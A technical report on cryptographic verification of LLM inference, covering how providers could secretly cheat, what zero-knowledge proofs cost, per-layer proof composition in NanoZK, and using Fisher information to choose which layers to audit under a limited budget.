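# Choosing which neural network layers to verify when the budget does not cover them all

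## Why a provider's computation is checked, and why the budget runs out

Verifiable inference means running a neural network so that someone other than its operator can check that the stated network produced the stated output. It is needed because most people who use large language models do not run the models themselves, but send prompts to a company, the provider, and receive text. The verifier checks the provider's account of how it produced that text, and is either the client or an auditor or regulator acting for many clients. The verifier must use far less computation than the provider, since anyone able to rerun the model would have little need for a provider.

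A client might pay for replies from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published model with about 32 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers a network learns in training. The provider could secretly run a smaller model of the same family. It could run the right model but quantise it more coarsely than agreed, rounding each weight to fewer bits to save memory and time. It could also return a stored reply to a similar earlier prompt. The client would receive readable text in each case. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a paper about proving this model's output, adds that the client cannot tell whether the provider cut the answer short or chose the words with the randomness it had promised.

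### How a provider can cheat

A provider can save money by doing less computation than it advertises. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites the daily expense of serving a popular model, and reports that users who thought GPT-4 was getting worse suspected OpenAI of secretly using a smaller model. The users could not check, because the weights are a trade secret. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses "model substitution" to cover smaller models, unannounced quantisation and stored answers, and reserves "computation forgery" for output that the advertised model did not compute from the prompt at all.

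*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives the fullest list of cheats. Besides those above, a provider can skip layers, drop the earlier turns of a long conversation, swap the hidden instructions that precede the client's prompt, or reduce how much the model reasons. It can also let a small model draft the text and skip the large model's check of the draft. These cheats affect different amounts of the computation, which matters to anyone who can check only part of it. Routing a request to another model makes every layer wrong, whereas coarsely quantising three of 64 layers leaves the other 61 computing correctly on the inputs they receive.

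Stored replies are an unusual case because the arithmetic behind them may be correct. Song's remedy is a nonce, a fresh random value that the client sends with each request. The proof must cover the nonce, so an old proof won't match a new request.

Most of these cheats measurably change the numbers inside the computation, but a client who receives only text cannot see them. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured changes in a small Llama model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next word-piece. When they ran the model repeatedly under different loads, rounding noise on the graphics processor moved the logits on one short sequence by at most about 4 in total. When they quantised the model to 8 bits, the smallest shift across 50,000 sequences was about 3,500. Even a single step of further training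 moved the logits by at least 471. A verifier with access to the numbers inside the computation could hardly miss changes of that size.

### What a proof establishes

Language models of the usual kind, transformers, read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer consists of $L$ layers in a row: 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the tokens exchange information, and a second part that processes every token by itself. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are its activations. With $h_0$ for the encoded prompt and $W_\ell$ for the weights of layer $\ell$, the layer computes

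$$h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; W_\ell),$$

and a last step turns $h_L$ into scores for the next token. The statement that this equation holds for one particular layer, with the right weights and the right input, is the layer relation. If every layer relation holds, and the first and last steps are also correct, then the output is correct.

The provider will not show its weights, so it identifies the right ones by publishing a commitment. This is a short value $c_W$ computed from all the weights by a function for which nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights with the same result. The provider cannot change the weights without changing $c_W$, and if the commitment is designed to hide the weights, it reveals nothing useful about them. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the provider then claims that it holds weights matching $c_W$ and that the model with those weights maps $x$ to $y$.

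A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that such a claim is true without revealing anything else, including the weights and activations. No such proof is absolutely certain. Its soundness error is the largest probability that a verifier accepts a false claim, and designers can make it very small. Solberg derives a soundness error of $2^{-103}$ for the Sable system, roughly one in $10^{31}$, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, because each one leaks a little information about the weights. This is harmless for an open model like Qwen, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights of a secret model.

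A proof also does not show which machine did the work, or when. Song points out that the provider proves that it has a correct record of the computation. The provider could answer with a model that needs less computation and produce the correct record afterwards, but that would take at least as much computation as honest service, and the record would still have to lead to the text that the client received.

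### Two meanings of "verification"

Researchers also use "verifying a neural network" to mean trying to prove that a trained image classifier gives the same label to every picture whose pixels each differ from those of a given picture $x$ by at most a small number $\varepsilon$. Such a proof is about how the network behaves on infinitely many inputs, whereas a proof of inference is about whether the provider carried out the computation as stated on one input.

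Proofs of computation and proofs of behaviour cannot replace each other, because a provider may run a fragile network exactly as promised, or may run a different network from the one whose good behaviour was proven. Wang makes the same distinction by excluding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, from NanoZK's threat model. The rest of this report is mainly about proofs of computation. It also discusses proofs of behaviour, because the people who work on them also have to decide which parts of a network to spend their effort on.

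### What a full proof costs

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. This suits addition and multiplication but not division, square roots and exponentials, which transformers use in every layer. For these operations, the prover usually shows that each result appears in a table of precomputed values. Sable makes about $10^{11}$ such lookups for one sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B.

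Proving time has nonetheless fallen very fast. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT took under 25 seconds to produce a GPT-2 proof on an ordinary server processor, when a rival system, ZKML, needed more than an hour. A year before zkGPT, zkLLM had handled models a hundred times larger in under fifteen minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports an independent timing of 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B.

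It is less clear how much of a reply these figures cover. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents its system as the first to prove every generated token of a reply efficiently. It describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as work on components such as softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The description of zkLLM comes from a competitor and is hard to reconcile with the whole-model timings that others report for it. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, and 1,855 a minute when many machines share the work.

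Those rates do not carry over to every setting. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's prover on 32 processor threads and needed 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small with a context of 16 tokens. At 174 tokens a minute, that would have taken under six seconds. Much of the gap may be fixed overhead, since going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8. As expected, larger versions took longer, with GPT-2 Medium needing 222 seconds and GPT-2 Large 526.

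Two systems from November 2026 moved the field to models that companies might sell. One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with academic and industrial partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion at a time, because it is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, and the verifier takes about 17 seconds to check an 18.78-megabyte proof. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, by Anthropic's account in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's main benchmark checks one generated token per request,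 but Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to the speed.

The other is Sable, which proves the whole reply, including the choice of each token and the decision to stop. In Solberg's benchmark, all but 16 of the 4,096 tokens belong to the prompt, but the work required depends on the total length and hardly at all on how the tokens are divided between prompt and reply.

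| System | Model | Hardware | What the run covers | Time to prove | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Solberg |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core processor | one token | 21.8 s | Solberg; Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve's prover (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 32 processor threads | 16 tokens of context | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
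| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens, one checked token each | 223 s | Solberg |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens, whole reply | 92.5 s | Solberg |

The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company has not named its proof system or released anything outsiders could run, so the claim is weak evidence for now.

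Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference they cover, or about 90 times as long as inference on a standard 8-bit serving engine. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of inference. Pal and colleagues wrote early in 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs were thousands of times slower than inference, but that figure is out of date.

These ratios also leave out the effect of converting the model to integers. The systems prove an integer version of the model, while providers normally serve a floating-point one, and their outputs diverge. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against the original's 83.2%. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every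 token. A provider who wants exact proofs therefore has to serve the integer model and accept its lower accuracy.

### What a budget buys

Solberg prices the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents of GPU time. The inference takes 1.86 seconds on the same GPU, or about an eighth of a cent at the same rate. A provider with a million such requests a day would need around 22 of these GPUs to answer them one at a time and around 1,070 to prove the answers.

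If a client pays as much for the proof as for the answer, that covers a fiftieth of the proof. With the proof's cost spread evenly over 64 layers, this is enough for about 1.3 layers, or less than one if the answer comes from the faster 8-bit engine. Paying ten times the price of the answer for the proof would cover about 13 layers. This is only a rough estimate of the scale of the problem, because Sable proves its layers together and they share some of the work, so a client could not simply buy part of the proof. A few more years of faster provers would ease the problem but not necessarily remove it, since models and contexts grow too.

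One response is to accept another kind of evidence that takes less computation, such as trusted hardware or statistical fingerprints of the activations. Another is to keep the cryptographic proof and apply it to fewer layers. NanoZK makes that possible by proving each layer separately. Wang proposes ranking the layers by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its parameters, and checking the highest-ranked ones first. Wang warns that "full soundness still requires verifying every layer". The error of $2^{-103}$ applies only to the layers that the verifier checks.

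The budget $B$ is the number of layers the verifier can check, and the audit set $S$ is the set of layers whose relations it checks. If $B$ is smaller than $L$, which layers should go into $S$, and how likely is the verifier to catch a provider that cheats?

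## How a network is split into layers that can be proved separately

A verifier can choose among layers only if the provider can prove them one at a time. Most proof systems for neural networks produce a single proof for the whole model. A transformer is fairly easy to split because each layer uses only the activations that the previous layer passes on. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its result, don't change this because they begin and end inside the same layer.

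NanoZK relies on this property. Wang presented a first version of the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A later revision changed how neighbouring proofs fit together and replaced most of the timings.

### From the forward pass to the verifier's checks

In the revised protocol, the provider first runs the model as usual and keeps the activations. An embedding step turns the prompt $x$ into the numbers $h_0$, the $L$ transformer layers turn $h_0$ into $h_L$, and an output step turns $h_L$ into the scores $y$. NanoZK treats the embedding and output steps as layers $0$ and $L+1$, so a model with $L$ transformer layers has $L+2$ layer relations.

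The provider then commits to the activations at every boundary. The commitment is a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to work out the multiplier from the result, which is the discrete logarithm problem. If $h_\ell$ consists of $N$ activations, rounded to whole numbers, the boundary commitment is

$$B_\ell = h_{\ell,1}G_1 + h_{\ell,2}G_2 + \dots + h_{\ell,N}G_N + r_\ell U.$$

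Here $G_1,\dots,G_N$ and $U$ are fixed public points and $r_\ell$ is a fresh random number. Without $r_\ell$, a verifier could test guesses of the activations against $B_\ell$. $B_\ell$ takes up 33 bytes however large $N$ is, and the provider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find a second list of activations with the same $B_\ell$.

Next the provider links the boundary commitments in a hash chain:

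$$c_\ell = H(c_{\ell-1} \,\|\, B_\ell \,\|\, \ell).$$

Here $H$ is the standard hash function SHA-256, the bars join the inputs end to end, and the chain starts from a fixed value. Each digest depends on the one before, so the last digest, which is 32 bytes long, fixes all the boundary commitments and their order.

The commitment to the weights, $c_W$, is the root of a Merkle tree. The provider hashes the weights piece by piece, then hashes the hashes together until one value, the root, remains. It can later show that $W_\ell$ belongs to layer $\ell$ of the committed model by supplying a few of the intermediate hashes, without using the other layers' weights.

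The provider makes one proof $\pi_\ell$ for each layer. The verifier sees $c_W$, $B_{\ell-1}$, $B_\ell$ and the layer number $\ell$. The provider proves that it knows activations $h_{\ell-1}$ and $h_\ell$ that match the two boundary commitments, and weights $W_\ell$ that match $c_W$, such that $h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}; W_\ell)$. This is the exact form of the layer relation. Wang uses the open-source proof system Halo2 with an inner-product argument (IPA), a method of proving statements about a committed list by repeatedly halving it. The length of the proof therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

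The verifier receives $y$, the boundary commitments, the digests and the proofs. It compares $c_W$ with the value the provider published for the promised model, recomputes the hash chain, and checks every $\pi_\ell$. It must also connect the chain to the actual prompt and output. The proof for layer 0 takes the prompt as a public input, and the provider reveals $r_{L+1}$ so that the verifier can recompute $B_{L+1}$ from $y$. These checks cover one pass through the model. Wang assumes that the provider always picks the highest-scoring token, and notes that random sampling would need additional evidence about the random numbers.

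### Why neighbouring proofs need the same commitment

A toy network might double its input in the first layer and add 3 in the second, so the correct output for the input 5 is 13. A provider that wants to return 7 could prove that doubling 5 gives 10, and separately that adding 3 to 4 gives 7. Both statements are true, but they don't prove that the network outputs 7 for the input 5, because the second layer started from 4 instead of 10. With a real model, a provider could similarly combine a proof of the first layers run on a new prompt with a proof of the last layers run on an old one.

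NanoZK prevents this by using the same $B_\ell$ as the output of $\pi_\ell$ and the input of $\pi_{\ell+1}$. Since the provider can't find two lists of activations with the same commitment, layer $\ell+1$ has to start from what layer $\ell$ produced.

The workshop version instead hashed the activations themselves with SHA-256. A proof would have to include the SHA-256 calculation to link such a hash to the activations inside it. According to Wang, this takes about 25,000 constraints, the elementary equations a proof system checks, for each 64-byte block of input. A boundary with 128 tokens, 768 activations per token and two bytes per activation fills 3,072 blocks, so it would need about 77 million constraints. In the revised protocol, the proof only has to open $B_\ell$, and the verifier does the hashing outside the proof.

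Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at the same arrangement in *zkComposer*. They build on systems in which each proof hides its activations with its own random mask, so two commitments to the same activations look different and the verifier can't check that they match by comparing them. Earlier methods for combining proofs add another proof that the two commitments contain the same values. *zkComposer* avoids this by having the prover commit once and open that commitment in both neighbouring proofs. Each opening reveals one number computed from the masked activations, so the mask needs enough randomness to cover all the openings. An ordinary boundary needs two openings, and a boundary whose values a later part of the network also uses needs three.

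The method does not require secrecy. Rahimi and Khalaj (2025), in *Range-Arithmetic*, also use the commitment to one layer's output as the next layer's input, but do not try to make their proofs zero-knowledge. For a four-layer network with about 10,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits, proving took 230 milliseconds and verification took 154 milliseconds.

### How likely a wrong answer is to pass a full check

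Suppose the verifier checks all the layer relations. Wang proves that a provider can get a wrong output accepted with probability at most

$$(L+2)\,(\varepsilon_{\text{IPA}} + \varepsilon_{\text{bind}} + \varepsilon_{H}).$$

The first term, $\varepsilon_{\text{IPA}}$, is the chance that the provider gets a proof for one layer accepted without knowing activations and weights that satisfy the layer relation. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{bind}}$ is the chance that it finds two lists of activations for the same boundary commitment, and $\varepsilon_H$ is the chance that it finds a SHA-256 collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest.

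If a wrong output has passed every check, the activations behind the provider's proofs start from the same prompt as those the promised model would have produced, but end in a different output. The two sequences must therefore first differ at some layer. That layer received the right input and gave the wrong output, so its layer relation is false.

The verifier accepted this layer anyway, so one of the assumptions must have failed. The provider may have proved a false statement, which breaks the inner-product argument. It may have used one list of activations in the proof before a boundary and another in the proof after it, which requires two openings of one commitment. Otherwise it must have substituted other boundary commitments or other weights under an unchanged digest, which requires a collision. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their separate chances,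 and adding those up over $L+2$ layers gives the bound.

A full check doesn't need the hash term, because the verifier already has the boundary commitments and can put the same $B_\ell$ into both neighbouring proofs, so a collision in the chain wouldn't help the provider. Sanjaya and colleagues have no hash chain, and their corresponding theorem needs only sound proofs and binding commitments. The chain matters if the provider first sends only the last digest and sends the commitments later.

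Wang sets each of the three terms to $2^{-128}$. For $L=12$, as in the smallest GPT-2, this gives $14 \times 3 = 42$ terms, and $42 \cdot 2^{-128}$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-37}$. In the revised paper, Wang gives $3 \times 10^{-37}$ and attributes the difference to rounding, but rounding can't explain it. The figure matches a 32-layer model, where $34 \times 3 = 102$ and $102 \cdot 2^{-128} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{-37}$. In the workshop version, Wang counted two terms per layer instead of three and got $2 \times 10^{-37}$ for 32 layers.

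These differences have no practical importance. The chance of a collision depends on how long the provider searches, so $2^{-128}$ is not a fixed value. After $2^{80}$ hashes, an enormous computation, the chance would be about $2^{-97}$. That is still negligible, and a model with several hundred layers would hardly change it.

### What the proofs cost

The revised paper's most detailed timings come from a 16-core desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. Wang timed the attention part of a layer and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), both separately and together. The MLP is the part that processes each token by itself. A layer's width is the number of activations per token, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2. The attention timings are for one attention head, whereas each layer of that model has 12.

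| Width | MLP | Attention | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.8 s | 12.4 s | 13.5 s |
| 128 | 5.0 s | 46.8 s | 50.2 s |
| 256 | 5.4 s | 184 s | no measurement |
| 512 | 6.0 s | out of memory | 31 s (projection for a GPU) |
| 768 | 6.3 s | no measurement | 68 s (projection for a GPU) |

The proofs are small, at about 2.0 kilobytes for the MLP and 2.2 to 2.5 kilobytes for attention or a full layer, not counting the boundary commitments and digests. The provider also runs a setup step once for each layer shape, which took 152 seconds for a full layer of width 64 and 312 seconds for width 128.

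Attention takes almost four times as long whenever the width doubles, while the MLP time barely rises, which is hard to reconcile with the proof that Wang describes. Halo2 arranges values in a table, and a proof contains at least one 32-byte commitment for every column that the prover fills. At width 768 the table has 16,384 rows and the proof has 2,016 bytes, so the prover can have filled at most 63 columns, or about a million cells. The table should contain all 4.7 million of the MLP's weights at that width, so the measured proof may have covered only part of the computation.

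A similar problem affects the MLP benchmark in the workshop version. At width 512, Wang counts 2,117,632 constraints, slightly more than the 2,097,152 multiplications that a single token requires. So the benchmark seems to cover one token, and a prompt of 128 tokens would need about 128 times as much work.

Wang timed full layers only at widths 64 and 128, and estimates the time at GPT-2's width of 768 by scaling up smaller measurements with the square of the width. The projection also assumes that a GPU would make the prover's most time-consuming operation, adding up many multiples of curve points, at least 15 times faster. Scaling the desktop time of 50.2 seconds at width 128 gives about 1,800 seconds, or half an hour, per layer at width 768. Even if the GPU made every part of the work 15 times faster, each layer would still take 120 seconds, while Wang projects 68. In Wang's own test the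 GPU was at best about twice as fast as the processor, which would leave at least 15 minutes per layer. Wang describes the projection as an order-of-magnitude estimate and does not claim to have reached it, but on these numbers it looks too low by more than a factor of ten.

The workshop version reports much shorter proving times than the revised paper. In its abstract, Wang reports 43 seconds to generate proofs, 6.9 kilobytes of proof and 23 milliseconds of verification for "GPT-2 scale transformers". The 43 seconds cover one layer, and about 37 of them are setup. All 12 layers took 8.6 minutes one after another, or 3.2 minutes with 12 workers. The workshop version also presents a proving time of 6.2 to 6.3 seconds as measured at every width from 64 to 768. The revised paper reports 50.2 seconds at width 128 on a faster processor and no measurement of a full layer at greater widths, so the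 workshop timings are best set aside.

Verification time is also unclear. The main text of the revised paper gives 41 seconds for 12 layers. One part of its appendix gives about 22 milliseconds for the same 12 layers, and another gives about 22 milliseconds per layer, which would make about a third of a second for 14 proofs in a row. Rahimi and Khalaj, who also use an inner-product argument, state that their messages grow logarithmically with matrix size but that the verifier's work grows linearly. If NanoZK's verifier scales the same way, large layers will take longer to verify than the milliseconds measured on small ones, and 41 seconds is the safer figure for planning.

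### Proving in parallel and leaving layers out

Once the provider has all the boundary commitments, no layer's proof depends on another's, so separate processors can make the proofs at the same time. This is harder with a single large proof. Most systems replace the verifier's random questions with hashes of everything the prover has written so far (the Fiat–Shamir heuristic), so the prover has to finish one layer's part before it can start the next.

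The best evidence that splitting speeds up proving comes from Sanjaya and colleagues, who proved all of GPT-2 for 64 tokens on a machine with 192 cores. They started from zkGPT, which makes a single proof. It took 160.5 seconds with 16 threads and 147.7 with 192, so the extra threads helped little. Making 12 proofs, one per layer, cut the time to 30.6 seconds. The total proof size rose from 109.2 to 268.6 kilobytes, and the additional boundary commitments took only 1 to 3% of the proving time.

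Making twelve proofs at once was therefore only 4.8 times faster, because the proofs share the same cores and memory. A provider with less memory can make the proofs one after another. This cut peak memory from 240.5 to 31.9 gigabytes, but proving took 288.5 seconds, about twice as long as the single proof.

Sanjaya and colleagues also divided the prompt into groups of tokens, with commitments to the attention values that later tokens need from earlier ones. For 256 tokens and 48 separate proofs, proving was 6.8 times faster than with one proof, but verification took 2.9 seconds instead of about 0.4.

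*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes another design, which cuts large matrices into blocks, proves each block, and merges the proofs step by step into one for the entire model. This suits a client who wants a single short proof of everything, but it is less suitable when the client's budget doesn't cover every part, because the final proof exists only once the provider has proved them all.

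NanoZK keeps the layer proofs separate, so a verifier can request proofs for only layers 3 and 8 of a 12-layer model. The provider still has to run the whole model and commit to every layer boundary. By the zkComposer measurements, this overhead is 1 to 3% of a full proof, which is noticeable when a single layer out of 12 is only about 8%. Wang states in a separate lemma that the accepted proofs cover only the layers in the audit set $S$.

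Counting the budget in layers is reasonable for transformers because their layers have the same structure and, as Sanjaya and colleagues point out, take the same amount of work to prove. The output step is an exception. In the smallest GPT-2, it multiplies by about 38.6 million weights, compared with 7.1 million in a transformer layer. NanoZK's selection procedure chooses only among the $L$ transformer layers, so the verifier has to budget for the embedding and output steps separately.

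The provider saves proving time only if it learns $S$ before it makes the proofs. If it makes all the proofs before the verifier chooses $S$, only the verifier saves work. But if the provider learns $S$ before it has committed to the boundaries, it can cheat in the layers that nobody will check.

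## Fisher information as a score for layers

If the budget covers proofs for only $B$ of the $L$ layers, the aim is to check the ones where a change would alter the output most. A sensitivity score estimates the size of this effect for each layer. Wang bases NanoZK's score on Fisher information, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s to measure how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown parameter.

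### From a change in the weights to a change in the output

For a prompt $x$, a language model gives every possible next token $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of one layer, written as a single long list, while all the other layers stay fixed. If someone adds a list of small numbers $d$ to these weights, the probabilities change from $p_\theta$ to $p_{\theta+d}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of the change:

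$$D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+d}) = \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta+d}(y|x)}.$$

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

For small $d$ there is a simpler formula. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y|x)$, meaning the list of its derivatives with respect to each weight, and let $H$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

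$$\log p_{\theta+d}(y|x) \approx \log p_\theta(y|x) + g^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d.$$

Averaging over tokens drawn from the model itself gives

$$D \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[g]^\top d \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top\, \mathbb{E}[H]\, d.$$

The first term vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since $g = \nabla p_\theta / p_\theta$, its average is $\sum_y \nabla p_\theta = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$. The same fact simplifies the second term. Differentiating $g$ once more gives $H = \nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta - g g^\top$, and the part with $\nabla^2 p_\theta$ also averages to zero. So $\mathbb{E}[H] = -\mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$, and after averaging over prompts as well,

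$$D \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[g g^\top\big].$$

$F$ is the layer's Fisher matrix. It has one row and one column per weight, and its $i$-th diagonal entry is the average squared derivative for weight $i$.

A model with one weight and two possible tokens shows how good the approximation is. Suppose the first token has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The derivative is $1-p$ when the first token comes up and $-p$ when the second does, so

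$$F = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

At $\theta = 0$ both tokens have probability one half and $F = 0.25$. If the weight rises to 0.2, the formula gives a divergence of $\tfrac12 \times 0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.005$, and the exact value is 0.00499. If the weight rises to 4, the formula gives 2 and the exact value is about 1.3. The formula therefore works better for small changes, such as rounding, than for replacing a whole layer.

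### Reducing the matrix to one number

A transformer layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 7.1 million weights, so its Fisher matrix has about $5 \times 10^{13}$ entries. The verifier needs one number per layer to rank the layers, and the right number depends on how the verifier expects the weights to change.

Suppose every weight receives independent random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The product $d_i d_j$ then averages $s^2$ if $i = j$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of $F$ matters:

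$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\, d^\top F d\big] = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[d_i d_j] = \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(F).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(F)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals the average squared length of the gradient, so computing it doesn't require the full matrix.

Now suppose instead that the change has a fixed total length $r$ and points in a random direction. Each of the layer's $|\theta|$ weights then receives on average an equal share, $r^2/|\theta|$, of the squared length, and the expected shift is

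$$\frac{r^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{|\theta|}.$$

NanoZK's score for layer $\ell$ is this last ratio, $I_\ell = \mathrm{tr}(F_\ell)/|\theta_\ell|$.

These two scores can rank layers differently. The table below uses $s = 0.01$ for the noise and $r = 0.5$ for the change of fixed length.

| Layer | Weights | Trace | Trace per weight | Expected shift from noise on every weight | Expected shift from a change of fixed length |
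|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| B | 3,000 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.0025 |

Layer B is more sensitive than layer A when noise is added to every weight, because B has more weights. If the total change is the same in both layers, it is spread over more weights in B, so A is more sensitive.

Both scores describe averages over random changes, but a provider could do more damage by choosing its change deliberately. Among all changes of length $r$, the largest shift is $\tfrac12 r^2 \lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F$, the most that the matrix stretches any direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so NanoZK's score is their average and barely constrains the largest one, which could be between 0.04 and 40 in layer A and between 0.02 and 60 in layer B. If A's eigenvalues are all equal and B has one of 30, NanoZK's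 score would still put A first, even though the worst change shifts the output by $0.02r^2$ in A and by $15r^2$ in B.

Coarser quantisation resembles noise on every weight. Rounding to multiples of a step $\Delta$ moves each weight by at most half a step, and if all errors in that range are equally likely, the mean squared error is $\Delta^2/12$. The expected shift is then about $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/24$, so $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is a better score for this cheat than the trace per weight.

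A cheat that changes every layer by the same total length is harder to think of, but there is another reason to divide the trace by the number of weights. If the computation needed for a proof grows with the number of weights, the trace per weight measures sensitivity per unit of computation. A verifier that can check only 3,000 weights could check layer B alone, with a trace of 60, or three layers like A, with a combined trace of 120. TinyTrain, a system for retraining networks on small devices, similarly divides each layer's Fisher score by the layer's number of weights and number of arithmetic operations, according to *AdaBet* (Tenison, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025).

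For the models Wang tested, the choice between the two scores makes no difference, because all the transformer layers within each model have the same number of weights. The choice would matter if the verifier ranked the attention and MLP parts separately, since in each layer of the smallest GPT-2 the attention part has about 2.4 million weights and the MLP part has about 4.7 million.

Both scores also depend on how the provider represents its weights. Inside attention, the model multiplies by a value matrix and later by an output matrix, with only weighted sums over tokens in between. If the provider multiplies the value matrix (and any bias added to its result) by 10 and divides the output matrix by 10, the model computes exactly the same function. But the derivatives with respect to the output matrix become ten times larger, and that matrix's part of the trace becomes a hundred times larger.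 A provider that publishes a commitment to its own secret weights could first rescale some layers this way, so that the verifier mistakes them for sensitive layers and checks them instead of others. Weighting each matrix's trace by its squared rounding step cancels the effect, provided that the step size scales with the weights.

### Estimating the score

The Fisher matrix averages over prompts and over the tokens the model might produce. Computing the average over tokens exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible token, and GPT-2 has 50,257 of them. In practice, one samples a single token for each prompt from the model's own probabilities and squares the length of its gradient. Over many prompts, the average of these squares approaches the trace of the matrix.

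A common shortcut uses the token that really comes next in a text instead of one drawn from the model. Researchers call the result the empirical Fisher. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as the usual choice, because it avoids the extra cost of sampling from the model. But the link to the KL divergence depended on averaging over the model's own tokens. In the two-token model with $p = 0.9$, the true Fisher value is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. If the first token follows only half the time in the text, the empirical value is

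$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41,$$

which is more than four times too large.

The most direct comparisons of these methods come from continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. A popular method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights with high Fisher values. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against the shortcut. Chaudhry and colleagues defended it by arguing that a well-trained network's predictions come close to the real labels, so the two versions should behave alike. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles recommended against it in 2019, based on theory and experiments.

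An error that multiplies every layer's score by the same factor does not change the ranking. The shortcut can change the ranking only if the tokens that the model predicts badly depend on different layers from those it predicts well. Nobody seems to have tested this for NanoZK's score, and Wang's definition does not specify which kind of token to use. The label "Fisher" does not specify this either. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the "diagonal Fisher" that uses labels from the dataset, then names the "empirical Fisher" as an alternative.

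van de Ven compared five ways of computing the values by training a small image network on five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures, one pair after another. The table gives the average accuracy at the end over 30 runs.

| Fisher values from | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| every label, all images | 84.91% | 972 s |
| every label, 500 images per task | 84.57% | 668 s |
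| one label per image, drawn from the model | 83.77% | 817 s |
| the dataset's label (empirical) | 83.28% | 817 s |
| dataset labels, squared in batches of 128 | 83.38% | 667 s |
| no Fisher penalty | 69.53% | 627 s |

van de Ven concludes that it is better to use fewer images than to approximate the average over labels. The evidence for this is modest. Exact computation beat the empirical version by 1.6 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.7. On an easier task, handwritten digits, all five methods came within 0.2 points of each other. The advice also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because each of these tasks had only two labels and a language model has tens of thousands.

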